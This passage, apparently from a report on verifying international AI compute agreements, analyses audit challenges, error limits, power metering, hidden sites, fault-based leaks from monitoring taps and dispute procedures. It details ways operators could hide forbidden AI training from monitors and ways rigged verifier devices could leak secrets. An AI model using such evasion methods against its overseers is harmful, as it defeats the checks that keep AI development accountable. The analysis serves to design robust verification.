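If a single failure counted as a violation, an honest operator would fail 96 per cent of its audits. The parties could instead set the limit at seven failures, which an honest operator would reach in about 4.5 per cent of audits. But an operator that cheats on 0.1 per cent of its records would produce between six and seven failures on average, half of which would occur without cheating, and would reach the limit only 46 per cent of the time. Raising the limit from one failure to seven also raises the smallest amount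 of cheating that the verifier can detect with 95 per cent confidence, from 94 accelerators to about 270.

More accurate checks would recover most of this loss. The laboratory experiment on hidden messages in model outputs had a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate assumed here. At that rate the parties could set the limit at two failures, which would raise the chance of catching 0.1 per cent cheating to about 87 per cent, with false alarms in about 4 per cent of audits.

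Nobody has published a failure rate for honest records in a working system of this kind. The closest evidence is on hardware. Cankaya and colleagues use data from the training of Meta's Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. If each failure spoiled one record in the invented data centre, 0.002 per cent of records would be affected. Mistakes in the operator's logs may well be more common than hardware failures.

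The operator also has some control over this rate. If the parties measure it during a trial period, an operator that plans to cheat can run its machines carelessly for a few months so that everyone regards 0.1 per cent as normal. It could then fix the machines and use the difference for secret work. A verifier could guard against this by measuring the error rate on its own machines of the same type, if it can buy them.

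Checks can also miss false records. If re-execution recognised only half of the false records it tested, the chance of 3,200 challenges catching 0.1 per cent misreporting would fall from 96 to 80 per cent.

### What random challenges can't find

#### Work without a record

Random sampling can't select a computation whose data never crossed a tap, because that computation produced no commitment, however many challenges the operator allows. The verifier therefore has to show that the declared work used up the available computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the argument a data centre would make, that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, and calls it non-trivial for most methods of checking.

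Power meters limit secret work less than was hoped. Measurement error alone would leave room for only a little, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds room for much more even with a perfect meter. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do its declared work with a method that uses less energy, let the verifier believe it used one that needs more, and use the difference for secret work.

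Leaving out cooling and other overheads, the energy limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's declared capacity, is

*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden

Here *h* is the share of capacity the declared work takes up, *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy use of a hidden one. Suppose the declared work takes up half the capacity and uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.5. The operator could then hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 40 per cent of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

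Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden work the meter could miss on Nvidia A100 GPUs. In the worst case, it could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a simpler number format in which the chip is twice as fast. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 41 per cent. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

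If the A100 results carry over, 5.9 per cent of the invented data centre is 5,900 accelerators. The meter is much coarser than 3,200 challenges, which can find 94, but it covers work that no challenge would reach. It also depends on the challenges, because Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work took place.

#### Hidden sites

The operator could also do the forbidden work in another building. Satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that they can't rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the operator actively conceals them. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

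More exotic sites seem less likely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible underwater, but only under demanding conditions, because large runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Maintenance would be much easier in a mine.

This gives operators a fairly good argument for a cap. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected, so an agreement is about as strong as its weakest part. If the verifier might overlook a secret site with 10,000 accelerators, there seems little point in demanding more customer data to find 100 in the monitored building. However, the operator could combine small violations in both places. It would also have to obtain chips for a hidden site without anyone noticing, while those in the monitored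 building are already there, so the case for a cap gets weaker as chip tracking improves.

#### Cheating that isn't random

If records can cover different amounts of computing, the operator could pack the same 876,000 accelerator-hours of secret work into 876 very large records. Only about one record in a million would then be false, and 3,200 random challenges would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. The verifier can counter this by weighting its selection by the amount of computing in each record, so that a record 1,000 times as large is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen. The verifier would need a reliable way to measure that amount, because the operator would understate it.

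The two sides could choose the records by a joint coin flip after the operator has handed over the hashes, so that the operator can't predict the challenges. This would also stop the verifier from using its challenges to go through a particular customer's records.

### Adding other evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If the layers are independent, the chance of cheating going undetected by all six is the product of the chances of it escaping each one.

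Suppose the operator allows 300 challenges a year and misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. The challenges then have a 74 per cent chance of missing this. Suppose also that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the project, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that all three miss it is 0.74 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of detection is 64 per cent. The verifier would need about 1,000 challenges a year to reach 64 per cent without the other two sources. A power meter would add nothing, because 100 accelerators are far too few for it to detect.

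The detection formula also shows roughly when whistleblowers help. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, but one with ten people has only an 18 per cent chance. The real chance for a small project may be lower, because its leaders can pick the people they trust most. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore suggests also looking for secret projects in other ways, such as tracing payments for rented chips or running sting operations that offer researchers work on a fake illegal project.

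The sources may also fail together. If the secrecy that keeps staff from talking always keeps intelligence agencies out as well, the two count as one source, and the chance of detection in the example falls from 64 to 48 per cent. Other countries also can't easily check national intelligence, and an agency may refuse to reveal how it got its information.

Outside evidence is most useful when it shows the verifier where to look. If a whistleblower names a month and a group of machines, and 10 per cent of the records there are false, 30 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, so a strict cap on challenges would hinder the verifier very little. However, a verifier could invent a tip to get at records that it wants for other reasons. The operator could allow the verifier to target 30 of the 300 challenges and have the rest chosen at random. This would lower the random challenges'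 chance of catching 0.1 per cent misreporting only from 26 to 24 per cent.

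## Handling faults, alarms and suspected misuse

A data centre full of monitoring equipment will produce faults even if both sides behave perfectly. For example, a tap might stop sending hashes, a hash might not match, or a technician might open an enclosure and find a component that isn't in the drawings. Any of these could be an accident, an attempt by the operator to hide something, or one by the verifier to get a secret out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this the attribution problem. If the parties accept every anomaly as a malfunction, either side can cheat and blame a malfunction, but if they treat every anomaly as a violation, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement.

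### The first few hours

A silent tap is the most urgent case, because an operator could send a whole model through an unmonitored link within minutes. The verifier would want traffic on the link to stop until the tap works again, but that rule would let the verifier cut the link at will by making its own tap fail. The draft recommends building each tap from several very simple devices that come from different supply chains, compute the same hashes and check one another. Traffic would then have to stop only if all of them failed at once.

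If a tap's hash differs from the operator's own, the operator should withhold the tap's hash, save the traffic it was computed from and tell the verifier. The hash alone doesn't show what went wrong, because the result of a harmless memory error and a smuggled encryption key both look like random digits. The two sides can test for a simple memory error by flipping each bit of the saved traffic in turn and hashing the result. For a one-megabyte block, this takes 8 million hashes, or a few hours on an ordinary computer. If one of them matches the tap's hash, a single flipped bit explains the mismatch. The operator still shouldn't release the hash, because a malicious tap could have chosen which of the 8 million bits to flip, and that choice can carry 23 bits of information.

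When re-execution gives the wrong result, Baker and colleagues recommend repeating the computation, since hardware errors are rare. They cite two studies with rates of up to about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, which would mean at most about 26 a year across 100,000 devices. A mismatch that reappears on a second machine almost certainly has another cause, which may still be innocent, such as a mistake in the operator's log.

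An operator that finds an unexplained part or signal should investigate it with the verifier present. If technicians detect a radio signal near a tap, for example, they can record the signal, cut the tap's outgoing fibre and call the verifier's representatives. The technicians then switch off the tap while both sides watch to see whether the signal stops. If the operator took the tap to its own laboratory first, the verifier could claim that the operator had planted the transmitter there.

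### Leaking by failing on purpose

Withholding wrong results stops their content from leaking, but the verifier still notices that a result is missing. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes how an attacker can exploit this in devices such as smart cards. The attacker briefly disturbs the card during a calculation and notes whether it still gives a correct answer. In a simplified example, the card always carries out a certain step but uses the result only if one bit of its secret key is 1. If disturbing that step spoils the answer, the bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. Withholding the wrong answer doesn't hide the bit, because the attacker can tell from the missing answer that the card used the step's result.

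A rigged verifier device can trigger its own faults at any time and use them to send information. One fault conveys at least one bit, and its timing conveys more. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a device that can fail at any second can send log₂(31.5 million), or about 25 bits, with a single fault. If the operator's equipment releases results only once a day, the timing can indicate only one of 365 days, which gives about 8.5 bits. With several faults, each possible combination of release times can encode a different message.

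| When results leave | Longest delay to a warning | Bits from 1 fault a year | From up to 4 faults | From up to 10 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any second | None | 25 | 95 | 227 |
| Once an hour | 1 hour | 13 | 48 | 109 |
| Once a day | 1 day | 8.5 | 29 | 63 |
| Once a week | 7 days | 5.7 | 18 | 34 |

A device that can choose the second in which it faults needs only 12 faults to leak a 256-bit key, instead of 256. At a site with 1,000 taps, the choice of which tap fails adds another 10 bits per fault.

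Fixed release times therefore need a second rule, a limit on how many faults the parties will tolerate before they investigate. The draft calls for an agreed limit but doesn't set a number. If honest equipment at a site fails three times a year on average, a limit of three would let chance alone trigger an investigation in about 35 per cent of years. A limit of seven reduces this to about 1 per cent, but a rigged device can then add four deliberate faults in a typical year without exceeding it. With daily release, those four faults carry 29 bits, so leaking a key would take almost nine years. A leak this slow poses little risk to an operator that changes its keys every year, unless a spy has already recorded data encrypted with the old keys. The limit has to cover all the devices at the site together, because otherwise a thousand taps could each use up a separate allowance.

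Both rules have drawbacks for the verifier. A day's delay hardly matters for a 60-day training run, but with weekly release, a forbidden project that needs 12 days could be more than half finished before the first warning. Break-in alarms would need a shorter interval, which would leak more information.

The operator can also abuse the fault allowance by causing some failures itself, for instance by interfering with a tap's power supply. If the parties overlook seven failures a year and each loses one hash covering a megabyte, only 7 megabytes of traffic go unrecorded. But if one failure disables a tap on a 100-gigabit link for an hour, up to 45 terabytes can pass unrecorded. The allowance should therefore limit the amount of unrecorded traffic as well as the number of faults.

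### Deterring a cheat who must stay hidden

Since the allowance will always leave room for some spying and some evasion, the agreement also has to make them not worth the risk. Cryptographers traditionally designed for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the rules but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. A malicious opponent may do anything, and protecting against it takes a lot of computation. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) added a third kind, which will cheat only if the risk of detection is low enough. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies, institutions and diplomats who would find it too embarrassing to be caught.

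Their model measures protection by a deterrence factor, ε. If an opponent's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability *p*, the honest side detects the cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. In one of their protocols, one party prepares two copies of an encrypted program, and the other picks one at random to open and check. If one copy is rigged, the second party finds it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, of which the second party opens nine, ε rises to about 9/10. Choosing at random among monitoring devices works the same way.

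The draft applies the model to both sides of an AI agreement. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

An operator that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records faces a 26 per cent chance of detection from 300 random challenges, so the penalty has to be almost four times the gain to deter it. With 3,200 challenges, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. A spying verifier's risk of exposure grows with each attempt. If it needs 12 deliberate faults to leak a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure by the twelfth is 72 per cent.

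Finding a suitable penalty for the verifier is harder. Expelling its devices would also end the monitoring, which an operator with something to hide would welcome. The agreement could instead make the verifier pay for replacements from a neutral supplier.

Deterrence also depends on whether a detected thief keeps the loot. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker versions of their model to a law that lets bank robbers keep the stolen money after their arrest. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, the penalty needed to deter such a robber has to exceed 1.1 times the value of the loot. If the robber loses the loot when caught, a penalty of just over a ninth of its value is enough. This is another reason for the operator to check each hash before releasing it.

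#### Where deterrence fails

A single theft, especially of a leading military model, can be worth more than any penalty the parties would realistically impose. The thief can also choose when to cheat. In the earlier conference version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell noted that the weakest form of their security model lets an opponent look at the other side's data before deciding whether cheating is worth the risk. A rigged tap could behave correctly for three years and cheat only when the operator loads the model that the verifier wants. Strict limits on how much data can leave protect the weights better than the fear of exposure does.

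Deterrence is even less effective against sabotage timed for the start of a war. A government that shuts down its rival's data centres on that day has already given up on the agreement and has no further penalty to fear from it, so even certain detection wouldn't stop the attack. The operator can prevent such an attack only by refusing devices that could carry it out.

Penalties also deter a cheat less if it can pass off its actions as accidents. If the verifier detects a false record 96 per cent of the time but can prove intent in only half of those cases, the effective chance of detection is 48 per cent, and the penalty has to double to deter cheating equally well. Aumann and Lindell discuss a similar excuse, a computer crash at a convenient moment. They point out that an honest computer can save its progress to disk before every message and carry on after a restart, so a crash that also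 destroys the disk would look very suspicious. This solution suits analysis computers better than taps, because saving progress requires memory, and the operator wants taps to have as little of it as possible.

Even solid evidence may not convince other countries. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that a party that detects cheating also receives a certificate it can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest side's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. This would be very useful in a dispute between rival states, but the certificate covers only cheating in the exchange of messages. It can't show outsiders what data crossed a cable or who put a radio in a tap.

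### Escalating a dispute

Baker and colleagues list responses, from mild to severe, to ambiguous evidence against an operator. The verifier first asks for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then check more records in the suspicious area. After that, the parties can agree to let the tests release more information or to let people examine the operator's declarations. The operator's own staff would examine them first, and the verifier's inspectors would do so only as a last resort. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

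Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty when evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise an operator could split one large violation into many small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. The same reasoning applies to a verifier whose devices always fail just within the allowance.

Arms control treaties offer two models for disputes about the verifier's own equipment. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union gave the host a lot of power. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*, the host's escort could impound any item that "can perform, or does perform, functions unconnected with" monitoring. If the head of the monitoring team objected and the escort wasn't persuaded, they recorded both views in a joint document, and the dispute went to diplomats or a joint commission. Meanwhile, the item stayed in storage that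 neither side could enter without the other.

That standard is too broad for AI data centres, because almost any programmable chip can do something unconnected with monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host narrower grounds for refusing equipment. Staff of the OPCW, which implements the convention, keep the inspection equipment in their custody and attach documents and devices that identify it. The host may examine each item on arrival while the inspectors watch. It may exclude an item that lacks this identification or doesn't match the approved description, but it may not exclude an approved item on suspicion alone.

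An AI agreement could combine the two. The operator could take any device out of service immediately, but would have to accept a replacement from a shared stock under joint guard, unless the replacement failed to match the approved design. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* similarly let the monitoring side keep spare parts at the site. With spares nearby, the operator couldn't use a vague suspicion to create a monitoring gap as long as the one at Karaj. If the suspicion concerns the approved design itself, every spare of that design is suspect too, so the stock should include a second design from another supplier.

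| Step | When it fits | How one side could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any unexplained fault | The operator can stall |
| Replacement from the shared stock | A broken or suspect device | The operator can keep rejecting devices that work |
| Joint examination | A strange part or signal | Either side can study the other's methods |
| More challenges | Repeated mismatches | The verifier can go after records that it wants for other reasons |
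| Challenge inspection | Signs of a hidden cable, room or site | The verifier can use it to look around a military base |
| Suspension | Strong evidence, or refusal of the other steps | Either side can provoke it |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site named by another country, and is unrelated to challenging a hash. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request one at any location in another member state. The inspected state can propose a different boundary for the search, and the two sides then negotiate the final one. Challenge inspections suit suspicions that can't be settled with a tap, such as that there is an undeclared building with its own power line.

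The usual timetable for chemical inspections would be too slow for some AI violations. Inspectors have ten days to write their report, which must reach the OPCW's director-general, with the host's comments, within 30 days of the inspection. The director-general asks the state about any remaining uncertainties only after receiving the report, and informs the OPCW's executive council if they persist. By then, a 60-day training run could be half finished.

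Suspension can mean that the monitoring stops or that the computing stops. If only the monitoring stops, the operator gains unmonitored computing time from every accusation it makes. It is probably fairest to keep machines without working monitors idle until the replacements are running. A one-day stop loses 7,200 accelerator-hours for a group of 300 accelerators and 2.4 million for a site with 100,000, so the parties should stop only the smallest group that the fault affects. The verifier could still cause such stops on purpose, but each one would count against its fault allowance.

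### Removing the equipment when the agreement ends

The parties to an AI agreement should settle how verifier equipment will be removed before they install any, because the agreement might collapse in the middle of a crisis. By contrast, monitoring under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in an orderly way. American monitors watched a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Russian monitors watched a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both operations ended on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

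A verifier that has hidden a shutdown function in a device can use it only until the device leaves the building, so the last days of an agreement are especially dangerous. Licence locks and devices in the data path should therefore come out first, and the operator should have cables ready to bridge the gaps. Passive taps can stay until the end, because they can do the least damage and let the verifier keep monitoring during the notice period.

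Devices with memory should never leave the building intact. Under START, impounded equipment normally went back to the country that had brought it, but returning a tap full of stolen data would give the verifier that data. Leaving the devices behind intact would expose the verifier's own secrets, since the operator could extract their signing keys and forge old records, or read the secret test questions in the analysis computers. Both sides therefore have reason to watch together while technicians shred the memory chips. If the verifier holds one of two keys to a finished model, a neutral party could keep a copy of that key and release it to the operator when the agreement ends.

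The operator can't take back the hashes it has already handed over. They reveal very little by themselves, but if a spy later steals the operator's archive, the hashes will prove that the stolen data is genuine. The operator can avoid this by destroying the archive, but then it can't prove its innocence if someone accuses it of an old violation.
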